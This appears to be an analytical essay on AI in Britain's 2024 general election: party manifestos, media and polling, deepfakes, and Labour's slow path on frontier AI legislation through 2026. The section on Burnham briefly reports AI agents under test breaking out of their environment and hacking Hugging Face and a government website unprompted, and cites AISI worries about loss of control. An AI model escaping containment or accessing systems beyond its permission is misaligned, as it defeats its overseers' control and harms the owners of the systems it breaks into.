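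Lack of space explains missing detail better than it explains the absence of the whole subject. The parties were also willing to write about disasters. The Labour Party called the climate and nature crisis "the greatest long-term global challenge that we face". The Green Party warned in its introduction that warming of 1.5°C would make human life on earth "unliveable", and it wanted Britain to start dismantling its nuclear weapons. But people had campaigned on climate change and nuclear weapons for decades, and voters knew what the terms meant, whereas frontier AI had been a political issue for little more than a year. The omission is good evidence that the parties did not expect the subject to win votes, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous they thought AI was.

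A party may also leave something out because it agrees with current policy, or because it has never thought about it. None of the six manifestos mentioned the AI Safety Institute, for example, though the Conservatives had set it up and Labour planned to write it into law. The manifestos alone don't show whether the Liberal Democrats and the Greens approved of it, wanted something stronger or had no opinion.

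Facial recognition raises the same difficulty. Ropes & Gray enter "N/A" for Labour. Police forces were already using facial recognition, so a Labour government could have let them continue without breaking any promise. Labour may have approved of the practice or only wanted to avoid an argument about it.

The inference is weakest for the Conservatives, because much of their policy was already in operation. Pinsent Masons (2024) opened its account of the parties' AI pledges with what the Conservatives had done in office. Their manifesto makes them seem less worried about powerful models than Labour, and perhaps less than the Greens, but they had done more about these models than any other British party. In February they had also published a longer case for binding rules than any Labour published before the election.

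Labour's manifesto also left out part of the party's AI policy. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* compared the manifesto's general promise of regulation with the party's fuller public statements on safety data and the voluntary codes.

Pledges can overstate a party's convictions too. Slaughter and May's *What do the Pope, the Republic of Korea and the Labour manifesto have in common* pointed out that the idea of binding rules was not new. Labour could therefore take it up at little political risk and look firmer than Sunak. But Kyle also argued for binding rules at London Tech Week, where some of his audience would have preferred not to hear it, which suggests he meant it.

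Kyle's speeches are fairly strong evidence that Labour saw frontier developers as a separate problem. The Liberal Democrats and the Greens appear to have cared most about rights and bias, but that does not show that either party had considered the risk of catastrophe and dismissed it.

### Was the panic about AI subsiding?

Tucker concluded from the manifestos that "the earlier panic around AI seems to be subsiding". He welcomed this because he thought there had been too little room for public debate about AI's place in society. His evidence was the variety of the pledges, which covered hospitals, creative work, growth and regulation, and gave voters a real choice between the parties.

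This view has some merit, since a panicked party would be unlikely to put AI in a chapter on art and sport, as the Greens did, or to compare it cheerfully with the steam engine. The Greens also promised to develop their own Digital Bill of Rights, covering social media and personal data, through "a broad and inclusive public conversation". Tucker wanted this kind of debate, although he credited only the Liberal Democrats with proposing one.

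But the manifestos cannot show that alarm had fallen, because no earlier set of manifestos had expressed alarm. Tucker himself found AI "near-absent" from party literature in 2019. The period he called a panic presumably came in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but Britain had no general election that year. Comparing 2019 with 2024 shows only that the parties had become more interested in AI.

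Tucker also explained the increase by "rising public awareness and concerns", which is hard to reconcile with a panic that was dying down. Both could be true if more people had become mildly concerned while fewer were terrified, but party pledges cannot show whether that happened. His method would also have made catastrophic risk easy to miss, because he sorted the pledges under regulation, innovation and public interest, with no heading for the dangers of the most powerful models, and did not cover the Ulster Unionists.

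The alternative explanation is that worry about these models had moved from headlines into institutions. By the time Britain voted, the government had a permanent institute for testing advanced models, and other countries were setting up their own. On 17 May, an international panel led by Yoshua Bengio published an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The report covered both malicious use and loss of control, and noted that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. The Seoul summit took place days later, and Slaughter and May noted that the next, in France, would be in early 2025.

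This explanation fits the two largest parties well. The Conservative government already had a testing institute and a series of summits, so it had less need to put AI safety in a manifesto, and Labour planned to keep the institute. The explanation fits the Liberal Democrats and the Greens less well, because neither party ran or mentioned the institute or the summits.

Institutions can also outlast the concern that led to their creation. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, but the French hosts called theirs the AI Action Summit. The change of name may have meant that governments' attention was moving away from safety, though in July 2024 it was too early to tell.

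The evidence available by polling day supports the institutional explanation better than the other one. Officials in several countries were doing more about the most powerful models than a year earlier, and so were the companies, at least on paper. Tucker was probably right that the manifestos were calm in tone, but that is better evidence of what the parties thought voters wanted to read than of how worried their technology spokesmen were.

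## How much AI featured in the campaign

AI took up less than 1% of each of the larger parties' manifestos in 2024. Neither the main academic audit of campaign news nor the pollsters tracking voters' concerns reported it as a separate issue. Much of the attention it did get was about its use as a campaign tool, especially fears that fake images and recordings would mislead voters.

### Space in the manifestos

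UCREL publishes the lengths of seven manifestos, those of the six larger parties and Plaid Cymru. In the table below, the amounts of text about AI for the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats are estimates. The Conservative and Labour estimates assume 25 words a sentence.

| Party | Total words, 2019 | Total words, 2024 | Text on AI, 2024 | Share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 20,106 | 25,305 | Seven sentences, perhaps 175 words | 0.7% |
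| Labour | 24,798 | 23,809 | At least four sentences, perhaps 100 words | 0.4% |
| Liberal Democrats | 26,163 | 21,366 | Roughly 150 words | 0.7% |
| Greens | 22,695 | 19,009 | About 145 words | 0.8% |
| SNP | 21,061 | 7,776 | 34 words | 0.4% |
| Reform UK (Brexit Party in 2019) | 1,883 | 6,701 | None | 0% |
| Plaid Cymru | 16,747 | 16,639 | None | 0% |

Altogether, about one word in 200 was about AI. The space a party gave to AI is a poor guide to how important its promises were, though. The Greens gave AI nearly twice the share of words that Labour did, but only Labour promised a law for frontier AI developers.

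Tucker described AI as "near-absent" from party literature in 2019, though the Liberal Democrats had proposed a "Lovelace Code of Ethics" for AI and personal data. AI featured more in 2024, even though the manifestos were shorter overall. By UCREL's count, the combined length of the seven fell from about 133,000 words to 121,000, and only the Conservatives and Reform UK wrote more than before.

### AI in the news

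For *Report 5*, Deacon, Kay and colleagues (2024) at Loughborough University analysed weekday election news from 30 May to 3 July. They covered every election item on five evening television bulletins and election stories on the most prominent pages of ten national newspapers. They recorded up to three issues per item. An issue had to take up more than ten seconds of a broadcast or two sentences of an article, so a passing mention of AI would not have counted.

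The electoral process, which includes polls and campaign strategy, made up 37% of all recorded issues. Taxation was the leading policy issue at 10%, followed by immigration and the economy at 6% each and health at 5%. Neither AI nor technology is among the 22 named categories in the results, although "culture wars" is, at 1%.

A further 3% went under "other issues", which would have covered AI along with transport and anything else that had no category. Coverage of AI could in theory have exceeded 3%, because a story about AI in hospitals might have counted as health and one about deepfakes as electoral process. But the researchers would probably have given AI policy a category if it had been a regular subject on the main bulletins.

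The audit did not cover weekends or the first week after Sunak called the election. It also left out specialist publications such as Computer Weekly, where the AI pledges got much more attention.

The manifestos did little to turn the news towards policy. In the week of 13 to 19 June, when four of the seven came out, Deacon and colleagues recorded coverage of the electoral process 330 times and of taxation 108 times. The next week, allegations about Conservatives betting on the election raised the count for standards and corruption from 26 to 130, and the taxation count fell by half.

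### What the parties chose to announce

The consultancy Public First (2024) logged what seven parties announced or confirmed during the campaign, up to 21 June. It left out older policies unless a party repeated them, and gave a source for each entry. The log therefore gives some idea of which promises the parties publicised separately and which they left for the manifesto.

The parties were making promises on tax to newspapers and broadcasters within days of Sunak's announcement, but every entry on AI cites a manifesto. The only promise in the technology section with a different source is Labour's plan to give bereaved parents access to data on their children's phones. The log also has boxes for each party's main message and leading policy on a subject. Most of these are filled in for health, but all are empty for technology.

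The log contains mistakes. It gives the Conservatives' spending on compute as £15 billion instead of £1.5 billion, and their investment in NHS technology as £34 billion instead of £3.4 billion. It omits the Greens' policy on AI. It also credits Labour's manifesto with a promise to keep the AI Safety Institute, which Peter Kyle made in his speech at London Tech Week. The log may have missed other occasions when politicians talked about AI. But Kyle was addressing technology executives and investors, and a party that wanted the general public to hear about its AI policy would have chosen a different audience.

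Other discussions of AI during the campaign were also for specialists. The Data and AI Civil Society Network's *Election Hub* lists two relevant hustings, events at which party representatives answer questions. One, on 19 June, covered science, innovation and technology, and the other, on 25 June, covered digital rights "in the age of AI". Organisations already working on these subjects ran both.

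### What voters said mattered

Ipsos telephoned 1,000 adults in Great Britain between 5 and 11 June for its *Issues Index June 2024* (2024). It asked them to name the most important issue facing the country and then other important ones. The NHS came first, named by 41% in answer to either question, followed by the economy (33%), immigration (30%) and inflation (29%).

The published results list 39 issues, including the countryside and the royal family, which were each named by less than half a per cent of people. AI and technology are not on the list. Ipsos grouped the answers of 11% of people under "other", and a few of them may have said AI. The interviews ended two days before Labour published its manifesto, so the results do not reflect any reaction to its promise of binding regulation.

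YouGov's weekly tracker for 10 June had similar results. *‘Nowcasting’ policy positions from party manifestos in the UK general election 2024* (Leslie, 2024) reproduces its nine leading issues, which did not include AI. The economy was top with 51%, health had 49%, immigration had 40%, and Brexit was last with 13%. This is weaker evidence than the Ipsos poll because YouGov asks people to choose from a list, so it cannot measure interest in subjects that aren't listed.

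Brexit might have crowded out smaller issues at the previous election. In November 2019, 57% of people named it as an issue, according to Ipsos' *Concern about NHS rises to equal highest since 2020*. No issue reached that share in June 2024, yet too few people named AI for it to appear in the results.

### Was technology everywhere or understated?

Some commentators thought technology had become central to the parties' plans. Computer Weekly read the 333 pages of the Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat manifestos and concluded that digital matters were "at the heart of" many critical policies. Raconteur's *Election 2024* (2024) said that technology had once been an afterthought in manifestos, but that each major party now wrote "at length" about AI, data centres, cybersecurity and deepfakes.

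*AI and data policies in the 2024 UK General Election* (2024), published by the law firm Ashfords three days before the vote, called AI and data "significant, though somewhat understated" topics in the manifestos. It said healthcare, housing and the cost of living dominated public discussion.

These views are compatible because Computer Weekly looked at how widely technology was spread across the manifestos, while Ashfords looked at prominence. Computer Weekly also counted broadband, online safety and digital skills, but AI by itself came up in promises on hospitals, the civil service, policing, industry and the arts. Most of these mentions were only a sentence or two long. Computer Weekly acknowledged that no manifesto had a whole section on the digital economy, and told readers they would have to read every page to find the relevant policies, which few voters were likely to do.

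Both of the more enthusiastic accounts exaggerate in places. "At length" overstates the seven sentences in the Conservative manifesto, and it is wrong for Reform UK, which wrote nothing on AI. The Conservative manifesto also barely recognised the need to "monitor, control and regulate AI", although Computer Weekly said that all the parties did so to varying degrees.

### Deepfakes and other uses of AI in the campaign

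Before the vote, many people expected AI to matter more as a way to mislead voters than as a policy issue. The Independent reported that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had warned that deepfakes could be used to invent political endorsements or confuse voters. The researchers said there was so far limited evidence of a direct effect on election results.

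The institute then monitored the campaign. Its researchers confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British election and 11 during that summer's elections in Europe, according to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. The IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) dates the analysis to June and July. In The Strategist's *AI disinformation*, the institute's security centre contrasted this "handful" of cases with earlier fears of a tsunami of fakes.

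The figure of 16 is probably a minimum. The researchers relied on published material, so they could easily have missed fakes that people shared in private groups. The figure also doesn't measure how many people saw each item or believed it.

In January 2025, the Alan Turing Institute told MPs there was "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. Stockwell gives two main reasons in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*. There was little of this material compared with false statements by politicians and influencers. The people who consumed deepfakes also often agreed with the message already, so the fakes hardened existing divisions rather than winning over undecided voters.

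The lack of conclusive evidence does not rule out an effect, which would be very hard to measure. But Labour won a majority of 174 seats, so it is implausible that 16 viral items decided the national result. They could have mattered more in a close contest for a single seat.

Some of the cases did harm without changing votes. Stockwell describes several:

- Networks linked to the Russian state put xenophobic AI-generated images on Facebook pages aimed at British voters.
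- Users in Britain made deepfakes of politicians to mock them and derail discussions.
- Others made deepfake pornography of female politicians, many of whom said they felt distressed or sick. Stockwell warns that more cases could discourage women from standing.

The pornography was the kind of deepfake that both Labour and the Conservatives had promised to outlaw. Their proposed offences would not have covered the other two cases unless the images were sexual.

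Because a Reform UK candidate's profile picture appeared to have been edited with AI software, people wrongly claimed that he did not exist, and he received online abuse. Some internet users also said they were unsure whether the election material they saw was genuine or made with AI.

AI also had legitimate uses in the campaign. Fact-checkers used it to sort politicians' claims and decide which to check first. Climate campaigners made a deepfake to complain that the election debates had included too few questions on the environment.

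Bots also spread low-quality political posts, but Margetts wrote in *The AI election that wasn't* that it was unclear whether anyone had used AI to write them. She thought the parties' targeting of online adverts was unsophisticated, partly because most platforms had tightened their rules on political advertising. She also cited research on OpenAI's GPT-4, in which messages tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than the model's best general message.

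Her essay appears in a collection by academics on the 2024 election. Four of the 11 chapters in its section on the digital campaign have AI in their titles, and all four are about how people used the technology. So researchers of the digital campaign paid AI a good deal of attention, but mainly as a tool.

### AI Steve in Brighton Pavilion

Steve Endacott, a Sussex businessman, stood as an independent in Brighton Pavilion and planned to use a chatbot called AI Steve to help him represent his constituents. The chatbot recorded questions from the public and, with the help of volunteers, generated policy proposals. Democracy Club's *AI Steve*, which reproduces his statement to voters, reports that if elected he would "physically" attend Parliament and vote as constituents directed through their feedback to the chatbot.

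One practical reason Endacott used the chatbot was that he kept a house in Brighton but lived in Rochdale, more than 200 miles away, which limited the time he could spend with constituents. He had written many of the initial policies himself, so voters were choosing a human politician who consulted them in an unusual way. *Election Q&A with Steve AI* (Booker-Lewis, 2024) introduced him to local readers as "Steve Endacott aka Steve AI", and UK Parliament's record of the result lists him as "Steve AI".

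Endacott came last of eight candidates with 179 votes, about 0.3% of the 52,363 cast. The Greens' Siân Berry won with 28,809. Brighton and Hove News' *Election result Greens hold Brighton Pavilion* (2024) gives 257 votes for Citizen Skwith, the Official Monster Raving Loony Party's candidate.

The result is weak evidence about attitudes to AI, because independents without a local following usually do badly and the Greens were defending the seat. The idea's novelty attracted national press coverage but few votes.

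### Why AI policy got so little attention

One possible reason AI featured so little is that the news media gave little coverage to policy. Loughborough University's *New analysis reveals 2024 General Election coverage was out of sync* reports that, compared with six earlier campaigns, the 2024 coverage was "conspicuously light on policy content". Even housing, which 17% of people named in the Ipsos poll, made up only 1% of the issues in Loughborough's audit, so a subject that hardly anyone named, such as AI, was unlikely to get much coverage.

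Voters rarely mentioned AI, and thin coverage does not explain this, since they named housing and the cost of living, which were also thinly covered. The Data and AI Civil Society Network accepted in its election guide that AI "might not come up on the average doorstep". Most people's worries in 2024 came from things they had already experienced, such as rising prices or a long wait for an operation. The possible dangers of an unreleased AI model were much more remote. Candidates who heard nothing about AI from voters had little reason to raise it, which gave voters less reason to think about it.

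There was also little conflict between the parties over AI for journalists to report. The Conservatives' manifesto did not attack Labour's plan to regulate frontier developers, and both parties wanted AI in the NHS. They argued much more over tax, and Margetts notes that Sunak's description of Labour's tax plans kept circulating widely after Treasury officials had refuted it. Neither party had a comparable line of attack on AI. This probably mattered more than the shortage of policy coverage, since journalists covered the tax row at length.

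Voters did have opinions on AI when asked. In a Turing Institute survey that Margetts cites, only about 6% of people remembered seeing a political deepfake, but more than 90% worried that deepfakes could manipulate public opinion or increase distrust. Asking about deepfakes prompts people to consider a danger they might not have thought of, whereas Ipsos asked people to name the country's problems themselves. Someone could worry about deepfakes and still put the NHS, prices and immigration first.

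Support for regulation is harder to judge, because people can worry about deepfakes without wanting a law for frontier developers. The Data and AI Civil Society Network collected relevant polling for its guide, but the two items on AI dated from late 2023, at least six months before the manifestos, so neither could test what voters thought of Labour's pledge. One was the government's regular survey of attitudes to data and AI. The other was *AI-pocalypse? No.*, from Labour Together, the think tank close to Starmer. The title suggests that it focused more on how technology was already changing Britain than on catastrophe.

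## What Labour did with its AI pledges in office

Labour took office on 5 July 2024. Over the next two years it acted on most of its smaller AI promises, but by the start of December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to regulate the companies building the most powerful models. Ministers first promised legislation, then a consultation on legislation, and by autumn 2026 they gave no date for either.

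### The smaller pledges

Ministers opened the Regulatory Innovation Office within the science department in October 2024 and later appointed Lord Willetts, a former Conservative science minister, as its chair. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the government gave the office much the same tasks as those set out in the manifesto, so Labour kept this promise. The office has no authority over AI developers.

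Labour did more for data centres than it had promised. In September 2024 ministers classed them as critical national infrastructure, and that December they told councils, in the revised National Planning Policy Framework, to identify suitable sites for them. The government then began naming "AI growth zones", where data centres would get faster planning decisions and help connecting to the electricity grid. From early 2026 a developer could ask ministers to treat a data centre as a nationally significant project, which takes the decision away from the local council.

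Planning was only one of the obstacles. In autumn 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, still said Britain lacked the energy and data centre capacity to build superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

The deepfake offence took longer to arrive. Parliament created it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law that June and makes it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to make one. Ministers brought the offence into force only in February 2026, after users of the social network X had made sexualised pictures of women and children with Grok, xAI's chatbot. This is the only one of Labour's AI pledges that clearly produced a new legal duty, enforced by police and courts. The duty falls on the people who make or request the images, which is all the manifesto had promised.

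In February 2025, the government announced an NHS trial in which AI would help to read breast scans from nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. Two specialists normally check each scan, and the researchers wanted to find out whether one could do so safely with AI's help. The trial was designed to test the manifesto's claim that AI would make diagnosis faster and more accurate. It will take years to learn from cancer screening trials like this one whether AI saves "potentially thousands of lives".

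Labour's promise of a National Data Library was much vaguer. In January 2025 the government's AI action plan recommended starting with at least five valuable public datasets, but it largely left open whose data the library would eventually hold and what companies would pay to use it.

In its plan for employment rights, Labour had also promised that employers would consult staff before introducing surveillance technology. The Employment Rights Act 2025 put much of that plan into law but left this duty out.

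### "Seek to establish the appropriate legislation"

On 17 July 2024 the King told Parliament that his ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Labour had made a firmer promise in its manifesto, which was "introducing" binding regulation. None of the about 40 bills that the government listed for the session was an AI bill, as Politico had forecast before the election.

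In November 2024 Peter Kyle, by then science secretary, still seemed to expect a law soon. He told a Financial Times conference that legislation the following year would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an independent body. The Guardian later reported that ministers had hoped to publish a bill before Christmas, but they did not.

On 10 January 2025 the government replied to the Commons committee that had hurried to publish its report before the 2024 dissolution. Ministers agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, according to the Society for Computers & Law, and said they would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. They never published that consultation.

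In their reply, ministers also clarified what Kyle had meant by putting AISI on a statutory footing. They said the aim was to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers, so any company could still have refused to hand over a model.

### The action plan and AISI's new name

Three days after that reply, the government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit for Sunak. Ministers accepted all 50 of his recommendations at least in part. These included a twentyfold increase in the public computing power available for AI research by 2030 and a yearly report from each regulator on what it had done to help AI innovation. In June 2025 ministers revived the Edinburgh supercomputer they had shelved the previous summer.

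Clifford wanted ministers to keep funding AISI, and he did not argue against rules for frontier developers. But the government had now agreed to 50 tasks for expanding AI, many with deadlines, while its promise to regulate AI had no date. With limited staff and little time in Parliament, the department was always likely to work through the 50 tasks first.

On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He announced the change around the Munich Security Conference, where he also warned that "losing oversight and control of advanced AI systems" would be catastrophic, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. The new name therefore did not mean that ministers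 had stopped worrying about frontier AI. If anything, the institute's work moved closer to the dangers that the 2024 manifestos had left out, though Kyle gave it no new powers.

### How the promise slipped through 2025

The name changed three days after the AI summit in Paris, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned governments against regulating AI too heavily. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Later that month the Guardian reported that ministers were holding back their AI bill partly to stay close to Donald Trump's administration.

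In June the newspaper reported that Kyle had decided on a "comprehensive" AI bill for the next session of Parliament, covering copyright as well as safety. This made the pledge harder to keep because it tied a fairly narrow measure on a handful of companies to a bitter dispute between AI developers and the creative industries. A comprehensive bill would also have gone well beyond the manifesto's wording, weakening the government's claim that the Salisbury convention protected the bill in the Lords.

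Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. City AM pointed out that the government had repeated its commitment at London Tech Week that June but had not even published a consultation. It quoted Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, complaining that there was "still no bill in sight" while companies raced ahead.

Ministers increasingly answered questions about the pledge by saying that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". This was the same as the Conservatives' sectoral approach, which Labour had never promised to abandon for most AI. But it does not address the case for the manifesto pledge, because no single regulator covers a general-purpose model, as Conservative ministers had accepted in February 2024. In October Kendall proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could test products with some rules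 temporarily relaxed.

Some in Labour wanted the government to return to its original promise. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025) quoted the manifesto and blamed "competing priorities" for the delay. It proposed a bill to make pursuing superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator. This would have gone much further than the manifesto, which did not propose banning any kind of model.

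Under Kyle's timetable, his comprehensive bill should have been in the next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, but it was not. Ministers instead carried over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the previous session (Osborne Clarke, *Cyber security*, 2026). Kendall's Regulating for Growth Bill did not contain the missing rules either. Six months later a Commons committee found that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance".

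### Burnham and the threat of a law

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, described AI as "largely peripheral" for him when he took office. He later admitted that colleagues "had to" persuade him to give the AI minister a seat in the Cabinet.

Two incidents involving OpenAI's systems changed his priorities. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had also broken into an Australian government health statistics website, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Nobody had instructed the systems to do this. Loss of control was now in the news, though none of the six larger parties had mentioned it in their manifestos.

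In September Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. British officials privately told AI companies that the country expected full visibility of new models, and threatened to legislate if they did not get it, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

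The threat was the closest Burnham's government came to the manifesto pledge that autumn. Kyle had wanted a law even if companies behaved well, whereas the government now threatened one only if they refused to cooperate. Such a threat can work faster than a bill if companies believe it, but they had some reason to doubt it after two years without even a draft bill.

Narayan was in no hurry to legislate. At Labour's conference that autumn he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, he promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the government also pledged to look at stronger legal protections against AI threats. It planned to do so through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the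 House of Lords.

Before the Budget of 28 October, the government announced another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory that would use AI to detect biological threats, AFP reported.

### Four guardrails and a "Manchester Compact"

Burnham made his fullest statement on AI on 30 November 2026 to the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the Commons committees. A cyber-attack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he said the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools.

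He also read from a letter AISI had sent him over the weekend. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, AISI staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They were particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement.

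Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails", which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it

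He wanted the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts the summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI would publish proposals for technical standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. At home, Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

The second and third guardrails are close to what Kyle had promised in opposition, when he called for companies to share their safety data and accept independent oversight of their tests. The manifesto had committed Labour to doing this through British law, but Burnham proposed an agreement among governments, including Trump's. Trump had told the UN in September that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. The G20 works by consensus and its statements are not legally binding, so even a successful compact would probably leave each country to decide whether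 to legislate.

Burnham admitted that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI became more capable, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). But he only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. The only bill named in Downing Street's account is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

### Does the cyber bill keep the promise?

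That bill mainly updates security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. It extends the rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It did not cover government departments like the DWP, although ministers promised a review of that after the November attack.

Ministers tabled the AI amendment on 19 October 2026, when the bill had almost passed through the Lords, and said that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation is the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, usually with much less debate in Parliament.

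Commentators disagreed about how far the amendment reached. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers would gain "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. On her reading, if an energy company used an American model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and fall under the bill. She objected that Parliament would have little chance to examine such a large power.

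In *Cyber security*, Miller, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, thought the clause too weak. He described it as a power to gather information after an incident in which someone loses "oversight or control" of an AI agent. Near misses, which he considered the best early warning, would be reported voluntarily, if at all. When MPs debated the bill in late November, the Labour MP Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to her.

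Both descriptions may be right, because a clause can give ministers wide powers and still be useful only after something has gone wrong. Either way, the clause differs from Labour's 2024 manifesto pledge, which would have placed duties on frontier developers because their models were among the most powerful. A developer's position under the cyber bill depends on whether an essential service uses its model or an agent causes a security incident, so a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own research might have no duties at all.

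The bill had not become law by the start of December, and the government had no other bill on frontier AI before Parliament. The clearest account of what was missing is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour MPs, including its chair, Liam Byrne. *Guardrails for growth* identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, several of which match proposals Kyle had made before the election.

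| What Labour proposed in 2023–24 | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers report to the government before training a very capable model | No legal duty, and the committee found controls on training insufficient |
| Independent oversight of safety tests | No requirement for anyone independent to verify a company's safety claims |
| Developers hand over their test results | No duty to provide safety evidence before release |
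| Developers protect their models from theft | No duty specific to frontier developers, though the cyber bill would extend security rules to data centres |
| AISI on a statutory footing | AISI has no legal power to obtain models |

The committee also wanted ministers to have powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment, which Kyle had never proposed. Its other concerns included protection for whistleblowers and stronger safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall after release.

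### Why ministers waited, and what their critics replied

Growth was the reason throughout both premierships. Ministers wanted American companies to build data centres in Britain, and during Trump's state visit in September 2025 American companies promised £31 billion of investment. New duties on those companies might have put some of that investment at risk. Smith adds that Britain depends on foreign models and needs to get them promptly. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

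Those figures support a weaker conclusion than Smith's. The UK had delays without any frontier law, so some delays must have had other causes, such as data protection rules or the cost of launching in a smaller market. If the EU's AI rules caused the whole difference in delays between Britain and the EU, copying them in Britain might delay about four more releases in every hundred. That would matter to a company waiting for a tool to fix its software, but it would not be a disaster.

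The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used economic growth as an argument for a safety law. It cited estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argued that people would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it, and that the recent break-ins had damaged that trust. Labour had similarly claimed in 2023 that clear standards would attract investment. The committee's argument is plausible, but the £400 billion is an estimate of what AI could add if businesses use it widely, not of what a safety law would contribute.

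Relations with Washington mattered at least as much, since a British law would have applied mainly to American companies. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. Burnham also stayed out of an initiative for global rules led by Norway and Finland, which more than 20 countries supported, including Germany and Canada.

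Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, told LBC that Britain had "special access to American AI models" through AISI, which was partly why the government would want to stay "in lock step" with the United States. He still thought Britain should sign the Nordic proposal and then try to broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply it.

The worry about access was reasonable, because a company facing new legal duties might offer less beyond what the law required. AISI had struggled to get early access in 2024, and by 2026 ministers had access they could lose.

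But in 2026 AISI lost access anyway. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining new American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Narayan announced on 12 October that testing had resumed, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain had not passed a law that could have provoked the block, so restraint had not protected its access. This weakens the argument that voluntary access is a good substitute for a legal right, but a legal right might not have helped either, since a company could not have complied with British law if the US government had forbidden it to.

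Developers had a reason to keep working with AISI even if some of the work became compulsory. They benefited from having its experts find faults in their models before release, and AISI's yearly budget was about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press figures.

Narayan gave a more surprising reason at the Labour conference, saying that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence because it lacked the infrastructure to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that this was "overstating the position under English law". Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but the law does not forbid training a model. Narayan's argument also missed the purpose of the pledge. Most leading developers train their models abroad,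 and Labour had promised to regulate them because people in Britain would use those models or suffer if they went wrong.

Those who wanted the pledge kept could also cite public opinion. In YouGov polling reported by City AM in September 2025, nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator, and 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe systems. These figures suggest that ministers risked little with voters by legislating; the pressure to wait came from companies and the US government. However, support that high usually means the question was easy to agree with, and it does not show that the issue would affect how people vote.

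Burnham's warnings in November made the delay harder to defend, because he described the danger in stronger terms than Kyle had used when Labour first promised a law. The writer Tom Ough, quoted in The Week, gave Burnham some credit for changing his mind but said "it reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long". If ministers waited for the Manchester summit before drafting a bill, they would have less than two years to consult on it and get it through both Houses, because the next general election must take place by August 2029.
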